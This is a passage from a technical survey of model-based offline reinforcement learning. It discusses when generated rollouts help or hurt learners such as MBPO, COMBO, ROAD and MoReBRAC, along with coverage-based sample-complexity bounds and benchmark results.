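Generated data can also stop a learner from improving. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with SAC on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Gym includes the walking robots that D4RL uses. The Control Suite has similar robots and the same physics engine, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its episodes don't end early after a fall.

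The learners ran online, collecting new data as they trained. MBPO used one-step rollouts, f = 0.05 and six seeds per task, with the same settings on both benchmarks. It matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks. On the 15 Control Suite tasks, it roughly matched SAC at best and did no better than its initial random policy at worst. The first paper reports no improvement on six tasks, while *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports none on seven.

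SAC learned these tasks, and MBPO without its generated data is SAC, so the generated data must have caused MBPO's failure. Another algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, builds on DDPG and predicts compressed representations instead of raw states. It also failed to improve on six Control Suite tasks when it used model rollouts, but learned them well without rollouts.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tested possible explanations:

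- **Model error.** They divided the size of the prediction error by the size of the true outcome, using data from the replay buffer. The ratio settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks, above 25% on the failing humanoid and quadruped tasks, and above 100% on the hopper tasks. A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%.
- **The share of generated data.** On two failing tasks, returns fell as this share rose. On humanoid-stand, where a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a very small share did severe damage.
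- **Poor settings.** They tried 174 variations of the settings across two tasks, in 441 runs, changing the size, learning rate and retraining interval of the model, among other things. None worked consistently. In one sweep on hopper-stand, the best run briefly reached a return of 93 before collapsing, while SAC averaged 300 after the same number of real steps.
- **Loss of plasticity.** Networks can lose their ability to learn after many updates. Resetting the dynamics model made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic every 20,000 steps rescued MBPO on two quadruped tasks, but SAC improved even more on most tasks with the same resets.

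Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the simulator. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Model error was therefore a major cause of MBPO's poor performance, but not the only one. Sims and colleagues found that short rollouts can fail offline even with true dynamics, but their explanation involves overestimated values, whereas Barkley and Fridovich-Keil mostly found underestimated ones.

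### Why the critic's values were too low

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value of any state lies between 0 and 100. On many of the failing tasks, MBPO's critic predicted either almost no return or a return of around −100 million. On the quadruped tasks, overestimation increased instead.

To find the cause, the follow-up study trained MBPO's dynamics model on the stored transitions of a successful SAC agent, adding them gradually as if they were being collected online. MBPO's own policy collected none of this data, so it couldn't have lowered its quality. On humanoid-stand, the recorded rewards were well above zero, but the model predicted rewards close to zero.

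*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* traces this to the training targets. The model predicts the state and reward together in one vector, and MBPO normalises the model's inputs but not these targets. If the reward is around 1 and a velocity is around 20, a 10% error in each gives squared errors of 0.01 and 4. If the model assigns both the same variance, the velocity error counts 400 times as much. A separate variance for each coordinate could in principle correct the imbalance, but here the reward predictions stayed near zero.

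Training on mixed batches passes this error on to the critic. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 at every step, so that the true value is 80, and the model predicts a reward of 0. If real and generated data cover the same state-action pairs equally, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.8f:

| Real share f | Average reward | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 |

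Rewards near zero can explain values near zero, but bootstrapping must also have amplified errors to produce values of −100 million. Layer normalisation in the critic removed the most extreme estimates, but MBPO still did not consistently outperform SAC.

A second fault was that MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next, s′ − s. This usually makes learning easier because most quantities change little in one step, but on humanoid-stand the model's predicted variance was much higher than on Gym's walker2d. MBPO samples next states from the predicted distribution, so a high variance adds noise to the generated data. Predicting s′ directly lowered the variance.

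Some of that drop may come from the choice of units. Changes in state vary less than the states themselves, so the same absolute error gives a larger normalised error for changes than for states. The policies' returns are better evidence that direct prediction helped.

### The repair and its limits

The follow-up's remedy, Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL), normalises the state and reward targets separately and predicts the next state directly. With these two changes, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed (three humanoid and two quadruped), and it still performed strongly on all six Gym tasks.

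In a comparison with three seeds per setting, normalising the targets brought modest improvements on its own, and direct prediction without normalisation left returns close to random. Using both gave strong, stable returns on the five tasks.

The repair failed on both hopper tasks. Their observations include a contact sensor whose signal jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a single Gaussian describes such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so something else must limit it on hopper-hop.

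### What applies to a fixed dataset

Both studies tested only online learning. The faults in the dynamics model should still occur offline, because they arise in supervised learning on stored transitions. An offline method that fits the same kind of model to a log with badly scaled targets can produce the same errors. If it then trains with f = 0.05, almost all the critic's rewards come from that model.

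Researchers can check for this without access to the environment by comparing predicted and recorded rewards on held-out transitions. Methods that use a known reward function, as Zhang and colleagues assume for TATU, avoid the reward error but not the noise in the state predictions.

When MBPO's critic undervalued everything, the policy stopped improving and collected little new or useful experience, which gave the model worse training data. This feedback loop does not occur in offline training, because the dataset stays the same however poor the critic becomes. The dataset may also already contain good behaviour.

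The symptoms could therefore be milder and harder to notice offline. Suppose a recorded action earns 0.5, while an untried action would earn 0.8 but the model predicts 0.05 for it. If the rollouts rarely contain the recorded action, the learner will prefer the recorded action and never discover that the other is better. This would look like too much conservatism.

Extra pessimism would not fix such a model, because MOPO, RAVL and COMBO would all push low estimates for generated transitions further down.

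The follow-up tested this online with two descendants of MBPO on humanoid-stand. M2AC, described earlier, combines filtering with reward penalties. MACURA rejects every transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so it can discard an entire batch. Both failed with the original model and recovered with the repaired one. MACURA still accepted harmful transitions, presumably because its networks shared the same errors and so did not disagree enough. Neither method was tuned extensively, so better settings might have helped somewhat.

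These findings also limit how far D4RL results generalise. D4RL's walking-robot tasks come from Gym, where MBPO's original model works well, so good offline scores on them are weak evidence that a method will work on tasks whose rewards and states have very different scales.

### Choosing β and f from the log

Offline researchers need a way to choose f without running each candidate policy. Yu and colleagues designed a rule for COMBO that uses only the critic. They train with several settings, compute the gap

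E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]

for each, and keep the setting with the lowest gap. The first term averages the critic's values over state-action pairs from rollouts and the second over recorded pairs. A low gap indicates that the critic does not overvalue the rollouts relative to the log. Yu and colleagues considered β = 0.5, 1 and 5 and f = 0.5 and 0.8, so the rule never had the option of a small real share such as MOPO's.

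The weakness of this rule is that COMBO's loss already minimises the same gap. With fixed targets and a table of values, the penalty changes the gap by

−β · Σ (ρ − d)² / d_f

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Take the earlier example in which two actions have frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 in the log and 0.5 each in the rollouts. The changes are:

| β | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
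| 1 | −0.76 | −1.08 |
| 5 | −3.81 | −5.42 |

If the targets are the same in every run, the rule selects the largest values, β = 5 and f = 0.8, even if the model is perfect and no penalty is needed. In real training, the policy and the targets change with the settings, so the rule doesn't always select these values. On the hopper's medium data, COMBO used β = 5 but f = 0.5.

The gap also depends on the scale of the Q-values. A stable run might average 60 on rollouts and 70 on the log, a gap of −10. A diverging run that averages 900,000 on rollouts and 1,000,000 on the log has a gap of −100,000 and would rank higher under the rule. Screening out runs with impossible Q-values first would prevent this, since known limits on rewards also limit the possible returns.

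Underestimation would also make the rule unreliable. If the dynamics model predicts rewards near zero, the critic assigns low values to the rollouts and the gap looks excellent. The rule can help detect overvalued rollouts, but it can't distinguish useful caution from a broken reward model. COMBO's competitive scores in 2021 show that the chosen settings were workable on those tasks, but not that they were the best.

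Later work has also dealt with tuning by allowing a little testing, as *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* does with a limited number of test episodes. Selection is then no longer fully offline, but the evaluation reflects how much tuning a method needs, so one that takes hundreds of trial runs to find a good f no longer looks equal to one that works at its default setting.

### Adjusting the mixture during training: ROAD

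A fixed f may also be wrong for part of the training run. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the mixture automatically for a related problem, in which a learner trains on a log and then continues online. The method sets the share m of each batch that comes from the log, and the rest is newly collected data. Both sources contain real transitions, so m is not the real share f.

ROAD treats the choice as a bandit problem with five options, m = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. It keeps one option for a set period, such as an episode, and then scores it by

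R = Δ_off − κ · Δ_on

Δ_off is the critic's average value for the current policy's actions at logged states, minus its average value for the recorded actions there. It estimates how much the policy has improved on the logged behavior. Δ_on is the same difference at newly visited states. Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of overestimation early in training. The weight κ is normally 1.

Suppose m = 0.5 gives Δ_off = 6 and Δ_on = 2, while m = 0.1 gives Δ_off = 9 and Δ_on = 8. The scores are 4 and 1, so ROAD favours m = 0.5 even though m = 0.1 has the larger predicted improvement at logged states. ROAD averages scores over recent periods and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried, so its choice can change during training.

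Yang and colleagues tested ROAD with IQL on 24 D4RL tasks, using four seeds:

| Way of choosing m | Average score |
|---|---|
| ROAD | 71.95 |
| Best single fixed value (0.1) | 62.15 |
| Replay that favours log data close to the current policy | 61.80 |
| Steady decrease from 0.5 to 0.1 | 59.00 |
| Random choice among the five options | 58.45 |

Choosing the best fixed value for each task after seeing the results would give an average of 66.4. ROAD beat that choice on 23 of the 24 tasks, though often by less than the variation between seeds. ROAD also beat random choice, which suggests that the score R matters and that variety in the mixture isn't enough.

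The Δ_on term was important on some tasks. On the hopper's medium-replay data, ROAD scored 99.1 with κ = 1 and 52.8 with κ = 0. On the halfcheetah's medium data, the scores were 74.6 and 72.3.

Calculating R requires only Q-values, so one could try the same procedure with generated data in place of online data. But a critic that overvalues unfamiliar actions would raise Δ_off, and there would be no new real transitions to correct the error. Yang and colleagues also assume that the log is large enough for the critic to be reliable at logged states, and they warn that R may become unreliable when the log is very sparse or narrow.

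Some methods vary the influence of generated data during training. ByteDance's system lowers f as training proceeds. CBOP reweights its model-based and model-free targets for each transition, using a local estimate of which source to trust instead of a single f.

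## When generated data replaces real data and when it does not

Recording real transitions is often slow or expensive, so the main practical hope for generated data is that a learner will need fewer real ones. One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same score from a smaller log. The real share f doesn't measure sample efficiency, because it is the fraction of a batch that is real, whatever the size of the log.

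### A model adds no observations

If a dynamics model is fitted to D alone, its rollouts contain no measurement that D lacks, so it isn't obvious why a learner should gain anything from them. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) makes this point about training from a replay buffer, and hypothesises that such training should match or beat using a model only to generate transitions from observed states for an otherwise model-free update. The worst-case analysis of Janner and colleagues also favours real data from older policies over generated data from the current one. They could justify short rollouts only by measuring how well the model generalises.

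In some settings a model provably adds nothing. A tabular model, for example, only reproduces the recorded frequencies. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) note in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a model also adds nothing to policy evaluation when it and the value function are both linear. A neural network model generalises beyond the recorded transitions, but so does a Q-network.

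Young and colleagues prove that learning a model can still yield more information from the same data in deterministic environments with known rewards and a known set of candidate dynamics. A model-based learner rules out the candidates that contradict the logged data, then computes the optimal Q-functions of those that remain. A model-free learner starts with the optimal Q-functions of all the candidates and rules out those that violate the Bellman equation on a logged transition. The model-based learner never has more Q-functions left than the model-free learner, and sometimes has fewer. If the candidates include every possible transition table, both learners end up with the same set.

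For example, suppose episodes start either in a corridor or at a junction with two doors, and there are two candidate worlds. In the first, the corridor leads to a red room and the prize is behind the left door. In the second, the corridor leads to a blue room and the prize is behind the right door. Both rooms are dead ends with no reward. The log contains a single transition, from the corridor to the red room. The model-based learner rules out the second world and chooses the left door. The model-free learner learns only that the corridor has value 0, which is true in both worlds, so it can't tell which door to choose.

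### Rules that are easier to learn than values

Young and colleagues also tested this with neural networks in nine-cell mazes. The log contained every transition from mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from the test mazes, which had two walls. One learner trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on the log. Two others trained a DQN on rollouts from logged states, one with one-step rollouts and the other with ten-step rollouts. In the table, a learner fails if most of its 30 runs chose a wrong action in at least one cell.

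| Test-maze transitions in the log | DQN on real data | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only the cell furthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

The model only has to learn that a move works unless a wall blocks it, and this rule is the same in every maze. The value of a move depends on the whole layout, so preferences learned in one-wall mazes can be wrong when there are two walls. Ten-step rollouts can also find the route from a single recorded cell. If the log has no transitions from a test maze, no rollout starts there and what the model has learned goes unused. The researchers chose these datasets by hand to make the effect clear, so the results show that the effect can happen but don't measure how common it is.

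Generated data can also help join trajectories that pass near each other but never meet, as in BiTrajDiff's two-room example. It can also help when the goal changes, as in the jumping task, where it accounted for most of COMBO's gain over CQL.

A generator that only imitates the logged data helps much less. On nine walking-robot datasets, TD3+BC averaged 73.7 with ordinary samples from Campa and colleagues' FaST generator and 75.4 with real data. IQL averaged 79.5 with the generated samples and 75.1 with real data, but about 90% of that gain came from the hopper.

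### How much the log must cover

Even a method that generalises well needs some real data about the behaviour it is meant to learn. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is how often policy π visits a state-action pair in the real environment, and ρ(s, a) is how often the pair appears in the distribution that produced the log. Take the earlier state in which the log has 60 uses of action A, 38 of B and 2 of C, and add an action D that the behaviour policy never takes. If the episode ends after one choice, the coefficients are:

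| Policy | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1.7 |
| Always B | 2.6 |
| Always C | 50 |
| Always D | infinite |

Many older guarantees require full coverage, meaning a finite coefficient for every policy. Action D alone violates that condition. Partial coverage requires a finite coefficient only for one good policy, so this log satisfies partial coverage if B is the best action.

Pessimism makes the weaker condition sufficient. Suppose a learner computes a lower bound on every policy's value and picks the policy with the highest bound. If a good policy has a value of 80 and a bound of 70, the chosen policy's bound is at least 70, and so is its value. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the good one by at most 10, the amount by which the learner undervalues the good policy. This holds however much the learner undervalues the other policies.

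Uehara and Sun's algorithm computes these bounds using the worst plausible model, as RAMBO does. Leaving out constants, they prove that its shortfall is at most

1/(1 − γ)² · √(C · ln(|M|/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of real transitions and |M| is the number of candidate models, which must include the true one. Matching "always C" to a given accuracy therefore takes about 19 times as much data as matching "always B".

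For environments with S states and a finite number of actions, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found how much real data is necessary. Up to logarithmic factors, a pessimistic planner using a model fitted to the log comes within ε of the best policy with

S · C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

transitions, where C is the best policy's coefficient. Halving the permitted error requires four times as much data. Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the worst case, using a slightly refined version of C. That bound applies to any algorithm that starts from the log, so generating more data from the log can't get around it.

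However, it covers worst cases with no structure to exploit. Suppose a state has two parts that evolve independently. In the log, the first part has the value 3 in 10% of transitions and the second has the value 7 in 10%, but never at the same time. A policy that always visits this combination has an infinite coefficient. Uehara and Sun show that a learner that knows the structure can use the coefficients of the separate parts, which are only 10 here. The maze model benefited from a similar structure.

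Without pessimism, data that covers one good policy may not be enough. Chen and colleagues used DreamerV3 agents with no offline penalty, and these did worse when trained only on the later, more expert half of another agent's data. Data collected purely for exploration often worked well, but scores were much lower on two difficult tasks. The most efficient remedy was again more real data from the agent's own policy. An average of 5.7% more real data, not counting the test episodes, was enough when Chen and colleagues collected it only if the model's error on test episodes exceeded 1.35 times its error on stored data.

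### Scores with less real data

If generated data replaced real data, model-based methods should have their largest advantage on small logs. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) found the opposite. It trained MOBILE, which uses model rollouts, and three model-free methods, including ANQ, a recent method with four critics, on fractions of D4RL's medium datasets.

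| Dataset | Real transitions | TD3+BC | IQL | ANQ | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 10,000 | 2.2 | 23.8 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| halfcheetah | 20,000 | 31.7 | 33.6 | 4.9 | −4.0 |
| halfcheetah | 40,000 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| halfcheetah | 1 million | 48.0 | 47.1 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| hopper | 10,000 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| hopper | 20,000 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 24.5 |
| hopper | 40,000 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 43.5 |
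| hopper | 1 million | 59.0 | 66.2 | 94.2 | 106.5 |

When trained on a million transitions, MOBILE has the highest score on both robots. With 40,000 on the halfcheetah, it does worse than a random policy, while TD3+BC nearly matches its full-data score. Gao and colleagues attribute MOBILE's failure to a model that overfits scarce data. MOBILE's settings may also suit large datasets better. Model-free methods can also do badly with little data, as ANQ does on the halfcheetah.

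Gao and colleagues propose making new transitions without a learned model. For each recorded transition, their method finds a similar recorded state. It then moves the state, action, reward and next state up to 20% of the way towards that neighbour's values. Half of each batch is real. These are ANQ's total scores over three robots, using the nearest state in the whole log:

| Data | 10% of the log | 10% plus interpolated data | Full log |
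|---|---|---|---|
| random | 35.8 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| medium | 148.3 | 205.2 | 239.7 |
| medium-replay | 43.3 | 68.3 | 241.7 |
| medium-expert | 302.2 | 306.0 | 312.3 |
| Total | 529.6 | 620.8 | 849.9 |

Interpolation recovered 28% of the total loss. It recovered 62% on medium data but only 13% on medium-replay data, where removing real transitions did by far the most damage. The medium-expert log was so redundant that ANQ performed almost as well with only 10% of it. Interpolating between random pairs of transitions lowered the total to 383.4, which is consistent with the paper's proof that its error bound grows with the distance between states.

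With 40,000 halfcheetah transitions, interpolation also raised MOBILE's score from −3.2 to 27.5, still well below TD3+BC's 47.2. With the full log, interpolation changed MOBILE's scores by less than a point. SynthER's success with 3% of walker2d's medium-expert data, described earlier, may also be partly due to the redundancy of that kind of data.

### MoReBRAC: good filters and a well-informed model

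MoReBRAC, the January 2026 method in *Beyond Static Datasets*, adds filtered rollouts to ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC. Its dynamics model is a recurrent network that reads the last ten states. Each generated transition has to pass three filters:

- **Familiarity.** A variational autoencoder scores how well the state and action fit its training data. MoReBRAC discards unfamiliar transitions and ends the rollout if the score is bad enough.
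- **Sensitivity.** Small changes to the input must not change the prediction much.
- **Dropout.** The model makes three predictions, each with different random parts of the network switched off, and they must roughly agree.

MoReBRAC then divides the predicted reward by a number that depends on the autoencoder's score. A divisor of 1.25 lowers a reward of 2 to 1.6 but raises a reward of −2 to −1.6, so this penalizes only positive rewards. After a warm-up on real data alone, a typical batch is 60% real, 30% generated and 10% transitions with especially high or low rewards.

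The table shows average scores over the three walking robots and five seeds. Full-replay data is everything an agent stored during its whole training run. SAC-RND is a model-free method that penalises unfamiliar actions.

| Data | ReBRAC | MoReBRAC | SAC-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 18.67 | 22.97 | 21.97 |
| medium | 83.37 | 83.39 | 83.4 |
| full-replay | 97.13 | 98.9 | 97.97 |
| expert | 106.1 | 102.37 | 105.63 |
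| All | 76.32 | 76.90 | 77.24 |

Adding generated data raised scores most on random data and lowered them on expert data. The paper's explanation is that expert data covers a narrow region and generated transitions dilute it. Each change comes mainly from one robot. On random data, the hopper's score rose from 8.1 to 19.1, which is 85% of the total gain. On expert data, the halfcheetah's score fell from 105.9 to 93.7, while the other two robots together gained a point. SAC-RND, which generates no data, scored almost as high on random data and slightly higher overall.

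The ablation, averaged over three seeds, shows how much the method depends on its autoencoder:

| Component removed | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.91 | – |
| Autoencoder | 29.64 | −61% |
| Reward penalty | 66.66 | −13% |
| Dropout filter | 72.57 | −6% |
| Mixed sampling | 75.05 | −2% |
| Sensitivity filter | 75.34 | −2% |
| Prioritised transitions | 76.15 | −1% |

MoReBRAC scores less than one point above plain ReBRAC when its autoencoder filters the rollouts, but about 47 points below when the autoencoder is removed and the rollouts are poorly filtered. The autoencoder also supplies the score for the reward penalty and ends bad rollouts, so removing it may disable all three protections at once.

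MoReBRAC's gain on random data is also weak evidence that generated data can replace real data. The researchers trained the dynamics model and the autoencoder on many D4RL datasets together, including expert ones. Even when the policy trained on random hopper data, its model had learned from recordings of much better behaviour, which ReBRAC never had. The argument that generated data adds no new observations doesn't apply here, because the model was trained on observations from outside D. Training the model on the target dataset alone would show how much of the gain remains, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

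### Landing a spacecraft with 25 trajectories

*Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ballentine, Bapat and Cowlagi, 2026) compares two data generators on a simulated Mars landing task, one of which uses an explicit source of information outside the real data. The "real" data consists of 25 or 1,000 trajectories from a simulator with wind, and each generator produced 1,000 more. The first generator is a standard variational autoencoder fitted to the real data. The second, MI-VAE, was also trained on 1,000 trajectories from a simplified simulator with no wind and a different mass, drag and thrust. It separates what the two sources share from what is specific to each.

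The learners were behavioural cloning and BPPO, an offline algorithm that starts from the cloned policy and improves it in small steps. The table shows the error at landing, summed over position, angle and speed and averaged over 200 attempts.

| Training data | Cloning | BPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 25 real + 1,000 simplified | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Standard generator, from 25 real | 15.3 | 15.0 |
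| MI-VAE, from 25 real + 1,000 simplified | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 real | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Standard generator, from 1,000 real | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MI-VAE, from 1,000 real + 1,000 simplified | 4.0 | 3.8 |

With 25 real trajectories, the standard generator helped cloning slightly but did not help BPPO. MI-VAE nearly halved BPPO's error, but left it 2.7 times as large as with 1,000 real trajectories. Training the learner directly on the simplified trajectories made it worse, so MI-VAE must have extracted something useful from them. With 1,000 real trajectories, both generators gave slightly worse results than the real data.

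Ballentine and colleagues used a single training seed and kept the policy that did best in a test environment, so the training was not fully offline. They say they compare real data with real plus generated data, but their description of the training sets suggests that some learners were trained only on generated trajectories.

Other sources can supply the missing information. Weltevrede and colleagues use a known symmetry to rotate ten recorded robot-arm trajectories by quarter-turns, which gives correct labels as long as the symmetry is exact. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) generates datasets for robot tasks that are missing from its training data. Even two datasets with only occasional successes greatly sped up later online learning, though the comparison also changed the learning algorithm, so the data may not explain all of the speedup.

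### Costs in computing, caution and testing

The computing time needed to generate data varies widely between methods. On one graphics card, Campa and colleagues needed 129 minutes to train FaST and 19 seconds to generate a million transitions. SynthER took 43 minutes to train and 29 minutes to generate as many. The difference in generation time matters most when a filter discards most of the output. Sampling five million transitions to keep the best fifth takes about a minute and a half with FaST and 2.4 hours with SynthER.

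Protecting the learner from bad generated data can also reduce performance. In the coverage example, a good policy worth 80 had a lower bound of 70. If extra pessimism reduces that bound to 30, the learner may choose a policy worth only 30. This is a particular risk when the log contains mostly poor behaviour. NEUBAY, which drops the uncertainty penalty, did relatively well on low-quality data.

Tuning filters, penalties, rollout lengths and f in the true environment can take as much real data as the method was supposed to save. Testing one setting for ten episodes of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 real transitions, as many as the smallest logs in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Testing 100 settings takes a million, the size of a full D4RL medium dataset.
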